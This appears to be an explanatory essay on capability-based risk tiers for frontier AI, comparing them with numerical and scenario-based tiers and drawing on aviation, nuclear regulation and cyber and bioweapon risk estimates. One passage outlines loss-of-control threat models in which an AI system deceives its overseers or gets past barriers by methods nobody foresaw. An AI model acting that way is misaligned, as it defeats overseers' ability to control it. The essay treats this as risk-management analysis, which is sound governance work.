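# Capability-based risk tiers for AI systems whose harms can be neither estimated nor described in scenarios

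## What is a risk tier, and where do capability-based tiers fit?

A risk tier is a level to which a developer or regulator assigns an AI system, with safeguards set in advance for each level. A developer might release a low-tier system to the public with ordinary monitoring. For a high-tier system, the developer might have to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run), block certain kinds of request, or withhold the system entirely. Most such schemes address severe harms from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems): help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and systems that escape human control.

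Developers have to choose these safeguards before anyone knows what harm a new system will do. A thief can steal the weights during training, and developers decide whether to release a system before the public has used it. Choosing later would also invite motivated reasoning, because a company that has just paid for a large model has strong reasons to find its risks acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists protection against such reasoning among the advantages of setting limits beforehand.

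An AI system can be sorted into a risk tier by a numerical estimate of harm, a scenario describing how harm would occur, or the system's capabilities. Capabilities are the easiest of the three to test but the least directly connected to harm, and specialists disagree about when tiers should be based on them.

### Risk, thresholds and tiers

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which further safeguards become necessary, such as the ability to give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Testers can partly determine in a laboratory whether a system has crossed a capability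 threshold. Whether it has crossed a risk threshold also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

Thresholds are the boundaries between tiers, so two thresholds make three tiers. People in the field use these terms more loosely. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy called its limits "risk thresholds" although, as Koessler and colleagues point out, the company defined them by what a model can do. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris, includes a note that no universally accepted definitions exist. Readers of company documents therefore need to check what each threshold measures, whatever it is called.

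### Tiers defined by numbers: aircraft and nuclear sites

Older industries can base their tiers on estimates of harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, classifies each possible failure of a large aircraft's systems by how bad the result would be, then limits how probable that failure may be. The scale below comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance to manufacturers.

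| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

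People often quote the last figure as if it covered the whole aircraft. It applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and its history explains why. When British regulators certified Concorde, they wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failures to stay below 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. Checking every hazard against that total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred such failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

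10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The well-known one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic aircraft failures therefore rests partly on a guessed round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under the whole scheme have been acceptably safe in service. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

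Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sorts the risk of one harm by likelihood. That harm is the death of a person living outside the site, caused by radiation from an accident. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and anything in between is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues give these figures per plant-year, but ONR's target applies to the combined risk from accidents at all the facilities on a site, which may have several.

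The regulator responds differently in each band. An operator above the upper line has to show that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term, and may face a shutdown. Below the lower line, inspectors stop pressing for improvements. In every band, the operator has the same legal duty to reduce risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A draft revision, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps both numbers but renames the lower one a "regulatory focus level", to make clear that it guides inspectors' attention and is not a target for operators. ONR expects to publish the final text in December 2026, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

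ONR also warns its inspectors not to let an operator draw them into refining a calculation until the result falls below a threshold, because a small revision to an estimate does not make an unsafe plant safe. Where a plant only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate. This warning is relevant to tiers of any kind.

People disagree about how much of this carries over to AI. In the discussion reported by the OECD, which included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, some participants objected that frontier systems are new, change constantly, have few past incidents to learn from, and serve so many purposes that nobody can list what might go wrong. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. The Concorde figure gives that reply some support, since regulators began with an assumption that experience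 later bore out. But aviation's numbers cover equipment failures, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on mistakes by crews and mechanics. Much of the risk from AI depends on what hostile people will try to do, which is even harder to predict.

### The Oxford memo's order of preference

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the groundwork for a common standard of AI risk tiers. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, June 2025), describes tiers as categories based on expected harm and ranks three ways of defining them.

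Where possible, they prefer quantitative tiers, which are defined by numerical estimates of how likely and how severe a harm is. They illustrate this with a grid of invented figures, in which an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. They suggest that cybersecurity may be ready for quantitative tiers. Defenders already record and report attacks, which gives a baseline for measuring any increase that AI causes. Small harms should also appear before large ones, because attackers using AI will break into weak systems before hardened ones, and each of these break-ins gives forecasters evidence about what comes next.

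For risks that nobody can measure in this way, Caputo and colleagues recommend scenario-based tiering. Risk managers write a core set of representative scenarios, each describing a course of events that ends in harm. The top tier corresponds to a fully realised scenario and the lower tiers to partial harms. The memo contains no worked case, but an illustrative scenario might be that fabricated reports cause public trust in news to collapse during an election. A system that could produce convincing fabrications on a small scale might fall in a low tier, one that could sustain a national campaign in a higher tier, and one that could cause the full collapse in the top tier. The scenarios should cover failed safeguards, effects on society as a whole, and interactions between systems, as well as deliberate misuse.

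In the memo, Caputo and colleagues mention the "partial appearance" of harms, which could mean harms that have already happened. But a tier that a system enters only after the damage would be of little use for choosing safeguards in advance, so the sensible reading is that a system's tier depends on how much of the scenario it could bring about.

Capability-based tiering comes last, for risks whose nature rules out scenarios as well. Risk managers should then define tiers by what a system can do. The memo covers this step in one sentence. It names no risk that needs the method and gives no guidance on which abilities to choose, where to draw the lines between tiers, or which safeguards to attach to them. The executive summary omits the step and mentions only "scenario- or source-based" modelling for risks that cannot be quantified.

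That brevity is odd, because capabilities come up throughout the rest of the memo. Caputo and colleagues want developers to forecast a system's capabilities before training and use the forecast to assign a preliminary tier. They also want further tests during and after training, and they expect capability evaluations (tests of how well a system performs particular tasks) to remain the baseline for judging risk. These positions are compatible with the brief treatment of capability-based tiers, because capabilities can be evidence for a tier without defining it. Under a quantitative scheme, test results are used to estimate harm, and the estimate determines the tier. Under a capability-based scheme, the test results determine the tier directly, so no one has to estimate or describe the harm.

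Safety regulators in other industries have also faced risks they could neither estimate nor describe in scenarios. The FAA exempts certain escape and emergency-lighting equipment from its probability rules because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to calculate the odds, and because the agency could not define suitable scenarios for manufacturers to test against. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. ONR, in its draft revision, lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard itself where that hazard is high or their knowledge of the risk is uncertain. Relying on something that can be inspected is therefore accepted practice in mature industries. The parallel with AI is limited, because escape equipment has one known purpose and engineers know which features make it work, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and someone must still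 decide which of its abilities are dangerous.

### Last resort or default?

A year before the Oxford memo, Koessler and colleagues had recommended a different order. They agree that risk thresholds are better in principle, because they limit the thing society cares about and allow comparison between, say, cyber and biological risks in the same units. Their objection is practical. Estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, while test results are much less uncertain. They therefore advise companies to proceed in three steps:

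1. Define risk thresholds, so that decisions have a principled foundation.
2. Use those thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A risk model, meaning an account of the causal steps from a system's features to a harm, helps to identify the level of ability at which risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards.
3. Make decisions about development and release mainly by the capability thresholds.

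On this view, capability is the working basis for decisions about every severe risk, including risks that could be quantified. Risk estimates inform the decision but don't settle it, and they should gain weight only as they become more reliable. Koessler and colleagues would use thresholds based on training computation only as a first filter, because computation is a cruder proxy for risk than capability is.

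European regulation has gone further in the same direction. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), must define their risk tiers by model capabilities and may add risk estimates. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" can use the chapter to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this class currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations. By mid-2024, the leading companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already voluntarily published policies built on capability thresholds.

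Both recommendations, which Jonas Schuett co-wrote, treat numerical estimates of harm as the ideal to work towards, but they differ on what a developer should do in the meantime. If capability-based tiering is a last resort, a developer that sorts its models by hacking ability has to explain why it did not estimate the damage from hacking. It doesn't have to if such tiering is the default. However, a developer told to estimate wherever possible may produce artificially low figures with what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility", while one allowed to assess only capabilities may never ask how likely the harm is, and may unknowingly set its limits for different abilities at quite different levels of risk.

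The two approaches differ more deeply in how they justify thresholds. For Koessler and colleagues, estimates and causal accounts of harm help to decide where a capability threshold belongs, even if those estimates are rough. In the Oxford order, developers turn to capability tiers only when estimates and scenarios have both failed, so they lack the information that Koessler and colleagues would use to set the threshold. They can still measure what a system does, but they have much less basis for deciding how much capability is too much. Whether capability-based tiering is a last resort or the sensible default therefore depends partly on how many risks can be neither estimated nor described in scenarios, and on whether a capability threshold can be justified without an account of the harm it is meant to prevent.

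## Which harms can be neither estimated nor described in scenarios?

Caputo and colleagues reserve capability-based tiers for risks that can be neither estimated nor described in scenarios, but they don't say how to recognise such a risk. They name three harms that are hard to quantify: loss of control over an AI system, damage to the information environment, and damage to fundamental rights. But a harm that nobody can quantify may still be easy to describe, in which case scenarios are enough. If a method fails only because data are missing, capability-based tiers should be temporary, but better methods won't remove an obstacle that lies in the risk itself.

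### Why estimates fail

The most familiar obstacle to estimating a harm is the lack of past cases, which makes an estimate less reliable and harder to check but does not rule it out. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and few near misses are on record. But an estimate does not strictly need a frequency for the event itself. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, put a probability on each and combined the results. Engineers could do this because they could list a reactor's likely failures in advance, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system. Where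 the smaller events also lack data, estimators ask experts.

A second obstacle is uncertainty so wide that the estimate could fall in more than one tier. Caputo and colleagues would give up on numbers when the error bars are "unacceptably large", but how large is too large depends on the tiers. The middle band of the British nuclear regulator's scale spans a factor of 100, so it can contain an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten but not one that is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Even a very wide range is enough to assign a tier if all of it lies above the top line. Ranges widen quickly when estimators multiply uncertain quantities. If each of four factors is half its true value, the product is sixteen times too low. This uncertainty comes mainly from the limits of present evidence, and more data would reduce it.

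Some harms have no agreed unit of severity. Governments compare deaths with money by assigning a value, though a disputed one, to a statistical life. No such figure exists for a less trustworthy press or an unjust refusal of asylum. Further measurement would not produce one, because people disagree about how much these things matter. The obstacle is therefore part of the harm itself, at least until the public or its representatives agree on a measure. Risk managers can still estimate the probability of such a harm and describe its severity in words.

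Finally, adversaries adapt. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example of phishing, fraudulent messages sent to steal passwords or install malicious software. An attacker learns from the first hundred failures, so a model that treats every attempt as identical will underestimate the chance of an eventual success. Defenders learn as well. Better methods won't stop attackers and defenders from responding to each other, but the main effect is that estimates go out of date sooner.

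### Why scenarios fail

A general-purpose system can contribute to harm in more ways than anyone can write down, so Caputo and colleagues settle for a representative set of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues point out that no objective standard exists for when such a set is large enough, even in cybersecurity. The list is incomplete because assessors lack the time and methods to finish it. A single credible scenario can show that a system belongs in a high tier, but scenarios can't show that it belongs in a low one, however many there are, because the dangerous path may be one that nobody considered. Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic way to search, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect, and trace paths to harm from each.

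Other paths to harm depend on inventions that nobody has made. A writer cannot set out the steps of an unknown technique without inventing it, so the obstacle lies in the risk itself until someone makes the discovery. The writer can usually still describe the outcome, such as an attack by some new method that shuts down a national power grid. But the writer cannot describe the steps that lead to it, and risk managers need those steps to tell a lower tier from a higher one.

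A third difficulty arises when many systems cause a harm together. Risk managers assign tiers to one system at a time, but dozens of systems might each put large amounts of slightly misleading text on the internet without any one of them doing serious damage. Caputo and colleagues note that society accepts the risk from all developers collectively, and that their systems may interact in ways nobody foresaw. A scenario can describe the combined harm without giving any reason to move a particular system up a tier. Capability-based tiers don't solve this problem, since they also sort systems one by one. A limit on the combined risk would address it more directly, but setting one would require the missing estimates.

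### The hard cases

Harm to fundamental rights is hard to measure but often easy to describe. Touzet and colleagues imagine a system that allocates healthcare or welfare and discriminates against some applicants because its training data reflect past inequality. Investigators could trace each step and count the wrongful refusals. The harm comes from the system doing its job badly, which is why Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards of incompetence from hazards of competence. Sorting such systems by capability could make matters worse, because it would treat the worse system as the safer one.

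Damage to the information environment can also be described in scenarios. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to its causes, for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The causes include convincing personalised fakes, human reviewers who miss them, and algorithms that deliver them to persuadable voters. Researchers could test several of these causes separately. A slow loss of trust across thousands of sources is harder to attribute to any one system, but capability-based tiers would be a poor remedy for it, for the reason just given.

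Scenarios can describe only part of the risk from loss of control. Its possible outcomes vary so much that Caputo and colleagues doubt anyone can estimate its severity, and it has no historical analogue. Touzet and colleagues still outline it, with deception or rapid self-improvement among the causes, restricted computing power among the barriers, and international shutdown plans to limit the damage. Their outline does not include how a system would get past each barrier. Security specialists can suggest plausible ways for an AI system of roughly human ability to do so. But a system much more capable than its overseers might use a method that none of them has thought of, and that part of the risk is a candidate for capability-based tiers.

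Unknown risks belong in this category because a harm must be identified before anyone can estimate or describe it. But developers can reduce their number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends open-ended red teaming, in which specialists probe a system for dangers without working from a fixed list. It gives the example of a model that can take in very long documents and might use knowledge from them to help with biological weapons. An assessment that considered only the model's training would miss this risk. Once testers find such a risk, developers can model it like any other.

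Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that automated AI research could worsen many harms without leading to any one in particular, so it may be another case. Even if it is included, the class is much smaller than the list of harms that are hard to quantify.

### What estimates look like in cybersecurity

Caputo and colleagues' optimism about cybersecurity rests on attack records that have large gaps. Researchers have widely studied the cost of cyber losses, but estimates of how likely those losses are remain largely qualitative, according to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that no public source has complete yearly figures even for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms.

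Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nevertheless built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. Each model expresses risk in dollars of expected damage per year:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To find the chance that an attack would succeed, they divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. In these models an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so they multiplied the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the step before. Small improvements across the steps therefore compound. An attack with five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed 33% of the time, and raising each step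 to 90% would increase that to 59%.

Murray and colleagues first set a baseline for attackers without useful AI, using case studies, threat reports and expert review. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. They took the problems from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 competition-style puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on a small firm. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This is called a Delphi study.

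With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty, a single model could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts for the other eight, and asked one human specialist to look for implausible answers. They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. They then drew random values from the network many times to get a spread of possible losses for each type of attack.

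In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, it was lower. Murray and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out some of the costliest outcomes.

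Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware model for small firms. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but consider the numbers useful for comparisons, such as judging which kinds of attack deserve attention first.

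The models also become outdated quickly. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them, which changes the steps a model should include. Murray and colleagues treated an AI system that could solve all of Cybench as a future case. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because the best systems already solved about 93% of it.

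A Bayesian network can include defences as well as attacks. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to judge when a cyber risk becomes intolerable. They work through phishing as an example but do not settle on a single threshold. The technique is limited because a quantity that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and because a standard network cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

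Anterola and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to a release decision. They considered a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and calculated how much extra damage it would cause if anyone could use it over the internet. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) and concluded that public access would add $67.9 billion a year. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and most of their total comes from many small crimes.

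The result is proportional to the starting figure, so it ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion across the interval, all far above $1 billion. The true uncertainty is greater, because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves and used single values for them. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders, but even if defenders cancelled out all the extra phishing and other commonplace crime, about $18 billion would remain at the central estimate. The calculation therefore gives a fairly firm answer about public release. It gives a weak one if only vetted customers can use the model, because the extra damage then falls below $1 billion at the central estimate and comes close to $1 billion at the high end of the interval.

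Anterola and colleagues estimated harm in dollars but did not use that estimate to define their lowest proposed threshold. Extra safeguards would apply once a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. The harm estimate helps explain why that ability matters, but the ability itself triggers the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, which Anterola and colleagues propose even in the field where harm should be easiest to estimate.

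The same method produced no figure for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues described six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, but judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold. Existing tests concentrate on the early stages, where information is the main barrier, and specialists have no agreed way to test how AI affects formulation or delivery. Touzet and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Righetti that converted test results into estimates of the probability and damage of bioterrorism, so researchers evidently differ on how much evidence is enough. The harm can still be described, and the difficulty in estimating it comes from the limits of present methods.

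### Do people fall back too early?

These figures are rough, but critics of capability-based tiers can fairly ask why developers don't produce more of them. Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, allow only two ways of stating how much risk is acceptable. They prefer a numerical limit on probability and severity together. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a numerical limit on the probability of a described harm, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

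Capability is secondary in this framework. Developers use a risk model to calculate which combinations of test score and safeguards would keep the risk within the limit. In an invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench must have a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Fixing any two of the accepted risk, the capability and the safeguards determines the third. With a capability threshold alone, nobody can calculate whether the safeguards are strong enough. Three of the researchers who wrote this framework also co-wrote the Oxford memo, which appeared four months later and includes the capability-based step that the framework leaves out.

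A developer who says that a risk cannot be quantified may only mean that it cannot be quantified precisely. Touzet and colleagues, who treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and never as its result, argue that numbers help even when uncertainty is high, because estimators can attach a level of confidence to them and see which step of a scenario AI changes most. They also reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that shows the options between no figure and a precise one. After identifying a hazard, an analyst can state the worst case, then a plausible upper limit, then a single best estimate. With more evidence, the analyst can draw a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage, and finally a set of curves showing how far experts disagree. For new or rare events, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest placing likelihood and severity in broad bands.

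This objection answers many of the reasons for falling back, but not all of them. Someone still has to estimate the probability of a described harm, and Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risk quantitatively remains difficult with current practices. Their two options also assume that someone can describe the harm. Red teaming may reveal it later, but a developer has to choose safeguards before then.

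Touzet and colleagues warn that people give figures too much weight, especially when they look precise. Jackson and colleagues reported a similar concern from their workshop, that where data are poor, a more detailed model may look more accurate even though its results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Estimates may also be too low, because a model that covers only some of the paths to harm leaves out the damage from the rest. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound. Such a figure can help in choosing between safeguards, but it is a weak basis for declaring a system safe.

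These are honest omissions. Developers have a motive to distort their figures, but none of this evidence shows them doing so. Some omissions instead raise the estimates of damage, since neither Murray and colleagues nor Anterola and colleagues count the benefits of AI to defenders.

False precision is therefore a reason to restrict how estimates are used in decisions. An estimate that is probably too low but still exceeds the limit is good grounds for stricter safeguards, but if it falls below the limit, it is little evidence that the risk is acceptable. Abandoning estimates would not remove the guesswork, because setting a capability threshold also requires a judgement about risk, and without an estimate nobody else can examine that judgement.

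### When to step down, and when to step back up

Caputo and colleagues call for criteria for choosing between numerical and qualitative methods but don't give any. The following test is one possible way to choose. It applies to individual decisions, because the estimate for Mythos-level hacking was good enough for one form of release but not for another.

1. Ask several independent experts for ranges of likelihood and severity, and list what the estimate leaves out. Use the estimate if the whole range falls in one tier. If it crosses a boundary, apply the higher tier while gathering more evidence. An estimate that omits serious paths to harm can justify a high tier but not a low one.
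2. Move to scenarios if the harm has no agreed unit of severity, or if the range is so wide that every system would end up in the top tier. A lack of past cases is not enough. Keep whatever part of the estimate is still usable, such as a broad band for likelihood.
3. Write each scenario out in full. Touzet and colleagues require the event that starts it, the conditions it needs, the steps in order, the safeguards that might stop it and the final harm. If there are too many scenarios, choose representative ones.
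4. Move to capabilities only if nobody can identify the harm, or if a necessary step depends on something that nobody yet knows how to do. If the difficulty is that many systems share responsibility for the harm, look for a limit on their combined effect.
5. At each move down, record the obstacle, the evidence that would remove it, and a date for trying again.

Developers should return to a method they had ruled out once the obstacle they recorded is gone. Red teaming might reveal a missing step and make a scenario possible. Separate teams might begin to place the same system in the same tier, or incident reports might let developers check parts of a risk model against events. Anterola and colleagues hope that the reporting required by the EU's AI Act and by California law will provide some of this data.

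Estimation could also become harder. Jackson and colleagues warn that as criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will find it harder to observe what attackers could achieve without it. They would then have no baseline for judging how much AI helps attackers, and might have to recruit participants and compare their performance with and without AI.

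## Why might a capability stand in for a harm that cannot be estimated?

Many harms require an ability that most people lack. If an AI system also lacks that ability, nobody can get it from the system, which limits the harm the system can add even when the likelihood and severity of that harm are unknown. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out ways to argue that an AI system is safe, calls this an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system would be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer removed every restriction. This reasoning can justify low tiers, but the case for high tiers is weaker.

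### The argument from a missing ability

Suppose that an extortionist wants to shut down a hospital's computers.

1. The harm requires an ability. The extortionist has to break into the hospital's network.
2. The extortionist lacks this ability and cannot get it elsewhere.
3. A system that cannot break into networks cannot supply it.
4. The system therefore cannot help this person cause the harm, however determined the person is and however much damage would follow.
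5. A system that can break into networks removes one obstacle. The extortionist must still decide to attack, find a hospital with weak defences and avoid arrest, so the harm is possible but may remain unlikely.

The argument fails if there is another route to the harm. The extortionist might bribe an employee instead of breaking in. Anterola and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with biological weapons, because attackers could obtain a dangerous agent in several ways. An assessor who treats obtaining the agent as a single obstacle will underestimate the attackers' chance of success.

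A capability also fails as a stand-in for harm when attackers already have it. A skilled intruder doesn't need help breaking in but might use the system to sort through stolen files. Assessors therefore have to specify the attacker. In their work on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues found that companies often don't make clear whether they are judging a model on its own or in the hands of a novice or an expert. Tests that leave out expert attackers may underestimate the risk.

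When the steps hold, lacking the ability is a better reason for a low tier than having it is for a high one. A system without the ability cannot add to the harm by this route, while the harm from a system that has it still depends on everything in step 5. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seemed to neglect how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

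The best reason to use capabilities when scenarios fail is that a missing ability can justify a low tier, which scenarios cannot do. A system that lacks an ability cannot cause harm by any path that requires it, including paths that nobody has described.

Showing that a system lacks a capability is harder than showing that it has one, because a system may fail a task only for want of good instructions or tools. Test results therefore give a lower bound on ability, as Caputo and colleagues note. An argument that a system lacks a capability also has to hold for as long as the system is in use. *Safety Cases* requires evidence that the system fails even after further training on the task, and that it will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it.

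### What a capability test leaves out

Murray and colleagues' formula for cyberattack damage can be adapted to give the harm that a system adds each year:

added harm = attempts × change in chance of success × severity

Attempts are the yearly total across all attackers, and severity is the average damage when an attempt succeeds. The formula resembles a national security rule of thumb that risk is a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) applies that rule to AI. The two match only roughly, because FAS counts an attacker's improved abilities as part of the threat.

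A capability test mainly helps estimate the middle factor, which is how much the system changes the chance of success. If it doesn't change that chance, the added harm is zero regardless of the other two factors, so a missing ability can be enough to rule out added harm even when those factors are unknown. If the system raises the chance at all, the added harm depends on both unknown factors, and even a tiny increase could matter if the severity were enormous.

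Suppose a system raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%. With 2 attempts a year, it adds 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 successes a year, or about one every 12.5 years. With 50 attempts a year, it adds 50 × 0.04 = 2 successes a year. The harm is 25 times greater in the second case, although the capability tier is the same.

The formula assumes that the system changes neither the number of attempts nor the severity. Anterola and colleagues use a fuller version that subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with it, so all three factors can change. The table below uses it to add two more invented cases. A laboratory test would give the same result in all four cases.

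| Case | Attempts per year, without and with the system | Chance of success, without and with the system | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers | 2 and 2 | 1% and 5% | 0.08 |
| Many attackers | 50 and 50 | 1% and 5% | 2 |
| The system attracts new attackers | 2 and 50 | 1% and 5% | 2.48 |
| Many attackers, but defenders have adapted | 50 and 50 | 1% and 2% | 0.5 |

The fuller version also shows an exception to the argument from a missing ability. A system that doesn't help people but persuades them they could succeed might raise attempts from 2 to 10 a year while the chance of success stays at 1%. It would add 0.08 successes a year, as many as the capable system in the first row.

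Tests measure even the middle factor only partly, because most cover only a few steps of an attack. If planning succeeds 20% of the time and the physical work that follows succeeds 1% of the time, the whole attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time. A system that raised planning success to 80% would do extremely well on a planning test but would raise the overall chance only to 0.8%. Anterola and colleagues expect a similar pattern in biology while the physical stages remain difficult, though they warn that laboratory automation and biological design software are already making those stages easier.

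Harm also depends on how a developer releases a system. Anterola and colleagues multiply their harm estimate by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use over the internet. A developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of that level to bring the estimate for Mythos-level hacking below $1 billion a year. The factors are their own rough assumptions, but the estimate falls even though the model's capability stays the same.

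Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, converted a capability into an estimate of risk for one harm, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. He assumed that AI would enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help attackers plan. In his model, the number of people capable of such an attack rises about 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. This is partly because he judges the newly capable people less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. His 90% range for the risk with AI is 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters gave similar central estimates, also with wide ranges. The capability result is a fairly precise input, and most of the uncertainty comes from the other numbers.

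### What the tiers assume

Capability-based tiers assume that a more capable system is riskier, but some harms come from a system's limitations. For these, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that assessors may need both risk estimates and propensity tests. A capability can also help defenders. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that stricter safeguards for some capabilities might prove unnecessary for this reason. Capability is also not a single scale, so two systems may have no obvious order. According to an outside analysis cited by Anterola and colleagues, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks, but its lead in finding the flaws was less clear.

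A "high" tier may also represent far more harm in one field than in another. Suppose again that a model raises an attack's chance of success from 1% to 5%. If there are 50 attempted cyberattacks a year, each causing $10 million in damage when it succeeds, and 2 attempted biological attacks a year, each causing $10 billion, the added harm is $20 million a year in the first field and $800 million in the second. A company that attached the same safeguards to both tiers would accept 40 times as much risk in biology, probably without knowing it. Participants in the OECD discussion warned against applying one standard to fields where the evidence differs so much.

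Developers usually test one system at a time, but an attacker can use several. One model might plan an attack and another write the software for it, even if neither crosses a threshold alone. Raman and colleagues cite research by Mangal and colleagues in which a group of open-source models outperformed single models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to infer real-world effects from capability tests when many systems interact.

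Comparing each system with its predecessor can hide a cumulative increase in risk. Five successive models could raise the chance of success from 1% to 6%, one percentage point at a time, and each change would look small. Jackson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal, and prefer to compare each system with people working without AI.

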